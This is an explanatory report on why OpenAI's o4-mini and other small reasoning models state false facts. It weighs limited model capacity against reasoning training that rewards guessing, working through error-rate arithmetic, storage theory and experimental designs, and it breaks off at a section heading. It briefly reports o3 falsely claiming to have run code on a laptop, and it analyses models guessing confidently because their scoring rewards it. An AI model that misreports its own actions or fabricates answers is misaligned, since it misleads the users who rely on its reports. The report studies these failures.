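# Model size or reasoning training: why small reasoning models make up facts

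## Why o4-mini raised the question, and the terms needed to follow it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state something false as if it were a fact, such as a wrong birthday or a prize that nobody won. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. In April 2025, OpenAI released two models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In its published results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o4-mini answered 48% of the questions falsely, compared with 33% for o3 and 16% for o1, a model from the previous year. All three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering.

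OpenAI (2025) published the figures in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The company found o4-mini's result unsurprising because "smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". That cannot explain o3's result. Fortune (2025) described o3 at launch as the full-scale model of the two, and a lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the cause because o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 did (59% against 47%). OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, both true and false, but wrote that "more research is needed to understand the cause of these results."

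o4-mini is small, and it belongs to a generation of reasoning models whose larger model also got worse. Its 48% could therefore come from its size, its training or both, and three numbers from one test are not enough to tell which.

TechCrunch was the first to report the story, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. Until then, each new model had usually hallucinated a little less than the last. As recently as December, OpenAI (2024) had reported in its system card for o1 that o1 hallucinated less than GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training. TechSpot relayed a hypothesis from Neil Chowdhury, a former OpenAI employee at the research nonprofit Transluce, that the reinforcement learning behind these models may amplify problems that earlier training methods had kept down. TechSpot treated Transluce's own findings as support, including a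 case where o3 claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro. This is weak support, because the laptop claim concerns what the model had done, not a fact it should have remembered, and one model's behaviour cannot identify a cause without a differently trained model to compare it with.

In May the New York Times reported that errors were rising with the new reasoning systems, in a story excerpted in IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025). By then some industry observers suspected that reasoning models were the main cause, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*. *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's international monitor of AI incidents, classed the news as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025)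 found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. The evidence was thin, since the version of the card he quoted on April 21 contained results only for PersonQA. OpenAI later added figures from a second test, SimpleQA.

### How a model comes to hold facts, and what reasoning training adds

A language model predicts what comes next in a text by running the text through a calculation. Its parameters are the numbers in that calculation learned during training. A model's "size" is its number of parameters, which may be a few billion or many hundreds of billions. OpenAI gave no parameter counts for o4-mini, o3 or o1 in the system card, so outsiders must rely on the company's statement that o4-mini is smaller, and they don't know by how much.

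Facts get into the parameters mainly during pretraining. The training program feeds the model huge amounts of text, has it predict each next word, and adjusts the parameters to make the word that followed more likely. If the text says that Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, the adjustment makes his name slightly more likely the next time the award comes up. The model stores the fact only as this tendency, not as an entry in a list of prizewinners. For a rare fact, which appears only a few times in the training text, the tendency may be too weak for the model to produce the name.

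A model that lacks an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, cannot work it out from patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labeling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it will never learn to label each picture with the animal's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows rules, but birthdays follow none, and a model that lacks the right date can still write a fluent sentence with a wrong one.

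Reasoning training comes later. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In mathematics and code, a program can score attempts by checking the final answer. Developers can also train a model to imitate written-out reasoning, or combine the two methods. These methods teach a way of working more than new facts. OpenAI describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, through which its models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The description leaves out which tasks earned a reward and what score, if any, the model got for "I don't know".

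### The two explanations

The *capacity explanation* is the view that small models fabricate more because they hold fewer facts. OpenAI relied on it in the system card, and its earlier *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) had suggested that small models score low because they typically have less world knowledge. The reasoning seems sound, though incomplete. A model cannot work out from general principles whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, so if the name is not stored in its parameters, longer reasoning will not supply it. A model with fewer parameters has less room for facts, and rare facts are the most likely to be missing. A small model would therefore be wrong more often than a large one even if both were equally likely to attempt an answer.

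But a missing fact does not by itself produce a false statement, because the model could decline to answer. OpenAI made this point five months after the launch of o4-mini. Its example was that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline, whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to judge how confident to be in its answer. Recognizing the limits of its knowledge may even be easier for a model that has little than for one that has a fair amount. The capacity explanation therefore covers when a model might make something up, but not why it does so instead of declining to answer.

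The *training explanation* is that reasoning models fabricate more because their training rewards guessing. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score zero, guessing can only raise the score. Chowdhury's hypothesis is consistent with this, and OpenAI researchers argued in September 2025 that standard training and testing reward a guess over an honest "I don't know". *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that the chain of thought also contributes, because training that encourages persistence leads a model to finish its line of reasoning when it should abstain, and to rationalise a wrong answer on the way. The paper also distinguishes between how many facts a model holds and how well it can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, a distinction that is relevant throughout the dispute. It argues that most of the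 progress on factual questions has come from adding facts.

The best evidence for the training explanation in the April figures is o3, which gave more correct answers than o1 but also more false ones. The explanation fits o1 and o3-mini less well. o1 is also a reasoning model, yet it had the lowest error rate of the three models in those figures. o3-mini is small and reasoning-trained like o4-mini, and TechSpot gives its error rate as 14.8%. In October 2024 OpenAI had suggested that reasoning might help a model identify questions it cannot answer. If training is to blame for o4-mini's errors, the cause must be something particular to the newer training, such as its amount or what it rewarded, because reasoning before answering is not enough to produce the effect.

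### Right, wrong or no answer

A model can get a factual question right, get it wrong, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions it gets right, and the *error rate* is the share it gets wrong. The *guess share* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined, which helps separate a model's knowledge from its behaviour. The name is slightly inaccurate, since some wrong answers are strongly encoded in the model's parameters and are not guesses in the ordinary sense.

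OpenAI published accuracy and error rate. The abstentions below are what is left over from 100%, and the guess share follows by division.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention | Guess share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
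| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

This arithmetic assumes that both published figures are shares of all questions. OpenAI's description of PersonQA mentions accuracy "on attempted answers", which suggests that they are shares of attempted answers only. But then accuracy and error rate would have to add up to 100%, and for o1 they add up to 63%.

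On PersonQA, if o4-mini had o3's accuracy but kept its own guess share, its error rate would fall from 48% to about 31%, slightly below o3's, so the difference between these two models is in knowledge. If it kept its own accuracy but had o1's guess share, the rate would fall to about 19%, close to o1's 16%. Most of the gap between o4-mini and o1 therefore comes from how readily they answer. On SimpleQA, all three models nearly always answered, so the error rate mostly follows accuracy.

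The April figures don't establish that size caused the first gap and training caused the second. Size might affect how readily a model guesses, and training might affect how much it can recall. Separating the causes requires a *matched pair*: two models of the same size and origin that differ in reasoning training, or in whether reasoning is switched on. The April figures contain no such pair.

### SimpleQA and PersonQA

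SimpleQA is a public set of 4,326 short questions, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human trainers wrote the questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. A second trainer answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. About a third of the answers are dates and about a quarter are people. The questions about the Rosenblatt award and Comrie's marriage both come from this set. The answer to the marriage question is Akiko Kumahira.

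A question also had to be hard. Trainers could keep it only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. o4-mini's 79% is therefore an error rate on questions selected to be difficult for models, and is a poor guide to how often its everyday replies were false.

Another language model grades the answers and counts hedged errors as errors. For example, if asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model that answers Wout Weghorst is marked right, but it is marked wrong if it adds that it thinks van Dijk scored too, though it isn't sure. After a third trainer checked 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) criticizes the original for drawing on too narrow a range of source documents and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

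The test measures *knowledge from memory* (the facts a model can state without looking anything up) only when the model has no web search. Wei and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 38% without search, while TechSpot reports that it reaches 90% with search.

Much less is known about PersonQA. OpenAI describes it as questions and publicly available facts about people, and uses it internally. Willison could find no further details in April 2025. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test or judge how rare its facts are without knowing how many questions it has, how obscure the people are, and how answers are graded. OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information, which might make facts about people unusually scarce in the training data of both its large and small models.

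Small differences between published scores mean little on either test. On PersonQA, OpenAI reported 55% accuracy and a 20% error rate for o1 in December 2024, then 47% and 16% in April 2025, when it said it had tested the latest version of the model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI reported an error rate for o4-mini of 79% in the system card and 75% in September.

### What "hallucination rate" can mean

OpenAI calls the error rate the hallucination rate. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses the same phrase for something else. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, its test of 6,000 questions, define the hallucination rate as

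incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + abstained),

which is the guess share, with a separate class for answers that are nearly complete but not detailed enough. The company Vectara runs a leaderboard on which the hallucination rate concerns summaries of a supplied text, counting only the texts that a model agreed to summarise. A good score there shows that a model sticks to its source, and need not mean that it remembers anything.

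Researchers also disagree about what a hallucination is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts only output that conflicts with the training data or with the text the user supplied. By that definition, if a model's training ended in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word for confident errors. They would not count a wrong answer that comes with an honest "I am not sure", although the SimpleQA grader would mark it wrong.

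From here on, a hallucination is a false factual statement that a model gives from memory as if it were true. This report uses "error rate" and "guess share" instead of "hallucination rate", even when a source uses a different name for its figure. The distinction matters because on PersonQA, o4-mini looks worst by error rate, while o3 looks worst by guess share.

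## What theory says about limited storage and rewarded guessing

The capacity explanation depends on how many facts fit into a given number of parameters. Researchers measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, because narrowing 365 dates down to one takes about 8.5 halvings. Picking one of 300 universities takes about 8.2 bits.

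### How many facts fit into a parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies alone so that they could count stored facts exactly. They generated up to 20 million biographies, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender at random. The models could not work out these details from patterns, so they must have stored whatever they got right beyond chance. Each biography contains 47.6 bits of information, including 16 for the full date of birth.

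When each fact had appeared 1,000 times during training, in varied wording, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After practice with questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters holds 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. At 47.6 bits per biography, not counting names, that is enough for about 294 million biographies. If this calculation were complete, even a fairly small model would have room for nearly everything in a quiz, and the capacity explanation would be hard to defend.

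But most facts don't come up 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, the models stored only 1 bit per parameter. In another experiment, seven eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, hardly any of whom came up twice. After 100 exposures to the remaining eighth, the models stored only a twentieth as much of it as they did when trained without the other text. The counts in the table are rough because they extend these rates to larger models than Allen-Zhu and Li trained.

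| Training | Bits per parameter | Biographies in 1 billion parameters | Biographies in 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 | 42 million | 294 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 21 million | 147 million |
| 100 exposures, mostly filler text | 0.05 | 1 million | 7 million |

The filler reduced how many useful facts the models stored because it was varied. When it repeated the same 1,000 people, the models stored the useful facts as well as before. When each useful text began with a special marker, similar to a web address like wikipedia.org, the filler reduced storage of useful facts by a factor of two instead of twenty. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in what they remember if their developers prepared the training text differently.

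The parameter count can mislead in other ways. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8% of them at a time, and an ordinary model with the same total held only 1.3 times as much knowledge, so memory depends on the total. Developers also round off parameters after training to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge stored, but rounding to 4 bits more than halved it.

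Other experiments give different figures for how many bits a model can store per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves. The models stored more as the data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Part of the gap between 3.6 and 2 probably arises because a model that learns facts from English sentences also has to use some parameters to learn English. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels.

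The practical estimates differ even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a calculation that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data, compared with the estimate of 7 billion parameters for all of Wikipedia. The experiments consistently show that doubling the parameters about doubles how much a model can store, but I would not rely much on any particular figure for storage per parameter.

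### Why frequent facts come first

A model cannot memorize most of its training text, whatever the exact number of bits it can store per parameter. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly 1/2,000 of that text.

How often a fact appears in the training text largely determines whether a model with limited storage keeps it, because pretraining reduces the total error over all the text, and a fact that appears 10,000 times contributes to that total 10,000 times. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, proved a version of this for a simplified network with room for a fixed number of features. If features are ranked by how often they matter multiplied by how much error they remove, the best such network contains as many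 of the top-ranked features as fit. A feature that removes one unit of error in 1% of examples ranks above one that removes five units in 0.1% of them. More data does not change the ranking, so a feature that was left out stays out.

Small networks also forget more between exposures. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and then brought it back briefly. A small network learned some of it each time, then lost it while training on common tasks. A large network had already mastered the common tasks, so training on them changed it little, and it could build on what it had kept of the rare one. The researchers then mixed new tasks into the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Both experiments used tasks rather than single facts such as birthdays, so applying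 the result to facts is an extrapolation.

Older evidence suggests that step is reasonable. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) found that BERT, an early language model, recalled about 80% of facts it had seen 100 times and almost none of those it had seen fewer than 15 times. Facts also competed for storage. When the researchers repeated exceptions to a rule ten times instead of once, BERT learned all of them, but its accuracy on facts that followed the rule fell to about 90%. Earlier work cited in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that full-size models answer questions about a person or thing more accurately when more training documents mention it.

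The capacity explanation therefore predicts that small and large models will differ most on facts that appear moderately often in the training data. Both should give Einstein's birthday correctly, and both may miss a birthday that appeared once in an obituary.

### From a missing fact to a false one

Storage limits explain why a model lacks a prizewinner's name, but not why it gives a wrong one. The best-known theory of why it does so comes from the paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announces a version of the paper for the journal *Nature* under the same title.

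The paper starts from the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If E is the number of possible false statements, count the model as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

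error rate in generated statements ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

The proof shows that both ways of failing the test lead to false output. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E and so generates it that often. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives too little probability to something that does occur in the text. A well-calibrated model gives the right total probability to the statements it rejects, so the probability missing from valid ones must have gone to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because valid and false statements each make up only half of the test.

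If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model that has to name a date has no basis for preferring one, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true one, which makes its error rate on the test 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, when the model generates a date, and picking dates at random does no better.

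The result requires δ to be small, which pretraining tends to achieve by pushing the model's probabilities toward the actual frequencies in the text. The paper reprints measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts its training text badly. The bound therefore applies to a *base model*, a model straight after pretraining. It does not show that a finished product such as o4-mini has to make things up.

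As *Innovation* (2026) points out, the framework Kalai and Vempala used in 2024 had no separate notion of truth. It counted a true statement as a hallucination if the statement could not occur in the source documents. The 2025 paper sorts statements into valid and erroneous, but it assumes that the training text is free of errors. Its authors expect error rates to be higher with real text, which contains errors.

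### The bound from facts seen only once

How many facts never made it into the training text? Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in a training text concern people whose birthday appears only there. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared, and a base model that names a date will nearly always be wrong about them. In full, with at least 99% probability,

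error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of examples, and E is the number of wrong answers per question. For birthdays, E is 364. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms take away about 2 percentage points, so a well-calibrated base model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples they take away about 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker.

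The formula uses facts seen once only to estimate how many facts were never seen. It doesn't imply that models forget what they have seen only once. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the bound is the same for a tiny model and a huge one trained on the same text. The bound cannot explain why o4-mini did worse than o3.

The paper's argument about poor models gives another way that size can matter. If even the best model of a certain type would make mistakes on the valid-or-false test, those mistakes carry over into the text it generates. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a 1980s model that looked only at the last two words. It could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind", because the deciding word, "he" or "she", came too early in the sentence. They do not apply this argument to parameter counts, but it seems to fit,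 because a model with no room for a fact cannot recognize it, however often the training text repeats it.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to stop them from making things up. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of this training to the way tests are marked. Under right-or-wrong marking, an answer with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. Any guess that could be right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday. Of the ten popular tests they examined, including tests of mathematics and programming, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. In OpenAI's own example, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave far more wrong answers.

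The paper proposes choosing a confidence threshold t, stating it in the question, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper mistakenly prints 2.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

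| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the mainstream tests that companies compete on, because adding another specialized hallucination test would change little while all the others reward guessing. They concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because it ignores hedged answers and treats a small mistake like a large one. Researchers have also built rewards for honest uncertainty into training.

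### What it takes to blame reasoning training

A model's error rate is the share of questions it fails to answer correctly multiplied by its guess share, which is the share of those questions it answers wrongly. On PersonQA, o4-mini failed to answer 64% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 75% of those, for an error rate of 48%. A shortage of stored facts raises the first share, and scoring that rewards guessing raises the second. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and because the shares are multiplied, each makes the other's effect larger.

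The scoring argument gives a reason for every model to guess, though, not just reasoning models. Evaluations don't change a model's parameters, and OpenAI itself wrote that they do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect models through developers, who prefer models and methods that score well. That pressure also applied to o1 and GPT-4o, so it doesn't explain why o3 would guess more than o1. In his talk on the paper, Vempala made a similarly broad complaint that training after pretraining penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error, and so destroys calibration.

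Reinforcement learning with checkable answers could supply what is missing, because the marking is the training signal. Suppose a model responds to a mathematics problem 100 times, giving 30 right answers, 60 wrong ones and 10 replies of "I don't know". If only right answers earn a reward, training reinforces those 30 responses, and "I don't know" becomes rarer because it earns no more than a wrong answer. The problems also always have an answer for the program to check, so the model never meets a question to which "I don't know" is the best reply.

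This mechanism is plausible, but the theory does not show whether a habit learned on mathematics carries over to questions about people. A model might learn to attempt every equation and still decline to guess birthdays. If all 100 attempts fail, they all receive the same reward, and training does not favor guessing over abstaining. Developers can also add unanswerable questions or reward honest abstentions, and OpenAI has not said whether it did so for o4-mini.

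Reasoning can also remove errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. But this question contained the letters the model needed, unlike a question about a birthday it never stored.

Reasoning training by imitation needs a separate argument because it involves no score. Its risk may be that a small model trained to copy a larger model's reasoning learns to state facts that only the larger model has stored. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that training on new information can first lower a model's hallucination rate and later raise it. If this also happens with copied reasoning, hallucination should rise more in small models than in large ones, and the effect would depend on both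 size and training.

### Whether a small model can know its limits

OpenAI rejects the idea that only large models can avoid hallucinations. It argues that a small model that has learned no Māori can more easily identify questions it can't answer than one that has learned some, and that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. For example, a model that gives all 365 birthdays the same probability is perfectly calibrated even though it has no information about anyone's birthday. However, a small general-purpose model has usually been trained on text about many of the same people as a large one and has retained fragments. By OpenAI's own reasoning, this partial knowledge makes it harder for the model to identify questions it can't answer than if it had learned nothing about those people.

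Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that the difficulty is more basic, because recognizing a falsehood also takes storage. They treat a model as a memory that judges whether a claim belongs to a list of known facts. They assume that its training data is perfect, that the list includes every true fact, and that it can reject claims. To accept every fact on the list and only a fraction ε of false claims, it still needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, it accepts about one false claim in 1,000, and each extra bit halves that rate.

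A question about a stranger's birthday has 365 possible answers. If each false claim independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking like a known fact, the chance that at least one wrong date does is about 30%. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes a little over 15 bits per fact, about 50% more storage than the 1 in 1,000 rate requires.

Guo and Li also find that when a model has too little room for all the facts, the best strategy under the usual training objective is to assign high confidence to every fact and equally high confidence to some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts, or being slightly unsure of everything, scores worse. They saw this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models further trained on made-up identification numbers and real book numbers.

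This weakens one of the arguments in the OpenAI paper. To show that hallucinations are avoidable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system works only if it has room for the whole database. Guo and Li's objection does not refute the scoring argument, since a model can have false memories and also guess too readily. Guo and Li also assume an idealized setting. A real model might save space by first checking whether it recognizes a name, although that would not help when it recognizes the person but does not know their birthday.

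If they are right, the capacity explanation is stronger than it first appears, because limited storage can produce confident errors even when guessing isn't rewarded. Teaching the model to abstain when its confidence is low would not fully solve the problem, since it would be as confident in some of its false memories as in the true ones. To match a larger model's error rate, a small model would have to refuse more of the questions it could have answered correctly.

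## Which comparisons can separate size from training

### One error rate, two factors

The earlier PersonQA arithmetic rests on an equation that applies to any factual test:

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × guess share.

The equation is true by definition. If a model gets c questions right and i wrong, and abstains on a, then 1 − accuracy is (i + a)/(c + i + a) and the guess share is i/(i + a). When the two are multiplied, i + a cancels, which leaves i/(c + i + a), the share of all questions the model gets wrong. The equation also holds for the test by Jackson and colleagues, because in both factors they count partly correct answers among the questions not answered correctly.

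The capacity explanation works mainly through accuracy and the training explanation mainly through the guess share. The error rate alone cannot show which factor is responsible, as two invented models illustrate:

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Guess share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 400 | 400 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 500 | 400 | 100 | 50% | 80% | 40% |

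Model A has few facts and is fairly cautious, while model B has many more facts and answers nearly everything. Raising A's accuracy to B's level would give an error rate of 25%, and so would lowering B's guess share to A's level. Adding enough facts to raise accuracy by ten points would lower B's error rate by 8 points but A's by only 5, because A would have declined half of those questions anyway.

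### Why the split is imperfect

Accuracy depends on how often a model declines to answer, as well as on the facts it has stored. Model A could probably have answered some of the 400 questions it declined. If it would have got 40 of them right, it can recall 24% of the answers, although its measured accuracy is 20%.

Reasoning training can also change accuracy at a fixed size. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, argue that writing out related facts helps a model reach an answer it would otherwise miss. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning improves recall even when the model must answer without written reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall but did not help in mathematics, so they may not use the facts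 they have as well as they could. Long training on mathematics might also lower accuracy by overwriting rare facts. That drop would look like a shortage of capacity even though training had caused it.

The guess share has a similar problem. A model may have a high guess share because it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, or because it answers despite signs that it is wrong. In the training explanation, "guessing" means only the second. Psychologists met a similar problem in studies of human memory. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) separates what people remember, how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and how willing they are to answer.

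Size could affect how well a model can tell whether it knows an answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied a related decision, whether a situation calls for using a tool. They measured a model's sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes cases that call for a tool from cases that don't, and its criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before using one. Within a model family, sensitivity rose with size. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model differed in bias, one leaning toward tool use and the other away from it.

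If factual questions work the same way, a small model could have a high guess share without being any more willing to guess. The evidence is mixed on how much a model's ability to judge its own answers improves with size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites research from 2022 that found larger models well calibrated about their own answers. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model was near chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but it found no steady improvement between 7 and 72 billion. Most of those tests were multiple-choice, so I would apply the results to questions about birthdays with some caution.

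Some wrong answers are false beliefs, at least in the sense that the model gives them high confidence. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate errors a model makes when its parameters don't contain the right answer from errors it makes when they do. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) looks for errors of the second kind in which the model is also certain of its wrong answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent wording of the question from errors that recur under every wording. All of these errors raise the guess share.

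The guess share depends on what the grader counts as abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) graded one reasoning model's replies in two ways. A language model that judged the content of each reply counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

### Four models from one family

A direct test would need four models. A developer would pretrain a small and a large model on the same text and give both the same chat training. It would then make two copies of each, put one through reasoning training, and train the other for equally long on ordinary material, so that the two copies differ only in the kind of training.

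The models should come from one family because developers' habits can hide the effect of size. In the tool-use tests by Dong and colleagues, models in several families moved toward a neutral criterion as they grew, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers pooled all the families.

The strict capacity explanation predicts that the small models have lower accuracy, that all four models have the same guess share, and that reasoning training has no effect. The strict training explanation predicts that both reasoning models have a higher guess share and that size has no effect. Hardly anyone would defend the claim that size has no effect, since small models do hold fewer facts, but the strict forms make the contrast clear. The error rates below are invented, based on the assumption that being small lowers accuracy from 50% to 20% and that reasoning training raises the guess share from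 50% to 80%.

| Assumed cause | Large, no reasoning training | Small, no reasoning training | Large, reasoning training | Small, reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity alone | 25% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Training alone | 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Both, independently | 25% | 40% | 40% | 64% |
| Both, with extra harm to small models | 25% | 40% | 40% | 76% |

o4-mini belongs in the last column, where capacity alone and training alone both give 40%. A single small reasoning model therefore cannot decide the question, however many questions it answers.

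When size and training act independently, training adds 15 points to the large model's error rate and 24 to the small model's, even though it raises the guess share equally in both. The small model's increase is larger because it has more questions on which a guess can go wrong. Its users therefore see a greater rise in false answers, but this does not show that reasoning training affects small models differently.

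If training itself harms small models more, which is the stronger sense of *interaction*, the effect must appear in one of the two factors. In the last row, training raises the small model's guess share to 95% rather than 80%. Training could instead make the small model forget half of its facts. Its accuracy would then fall from 20% to 10%, and with a guess share of 80%, its error rate would be 72%.

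The same multiplication makes it hard to divide a gap in error rates between the two causes. The large model's error rate is 25% and the small reasoning model's is 64%, a gap of 39 points. Changing accuracy first attributes 15 of those points to knowledge and 24 to guessing, while changing the guess share first reverses the numbers. Ratios avoid this problem because each change multiplies the error rate by 1.6 in either order.

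An interaction also takes more data to detect than a simple difference. With 1,000 questions per model and error rates near 40%, the margin of error is about 3 points for each model. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its margin is about 6 points if the four sets of results are independent. Asking all four models the same questions usually reduces that margin.

Public models come fairly close to this design. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) lists ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters beside reasoning models of the same sizes, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models to imitate its own R1. The models at any two of these sizes fill the design's four cells. But DeepSeek started from mathematics versions of Qwen for the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter models and from the general version for the 14 billion one, so the pairs at the two smaller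 sizes differ in more than reasoning training. All three pairs also test the effect of imitation, whereas o4-mini's training included reinforcement learning.

### What the feasible comparisons hold fixed

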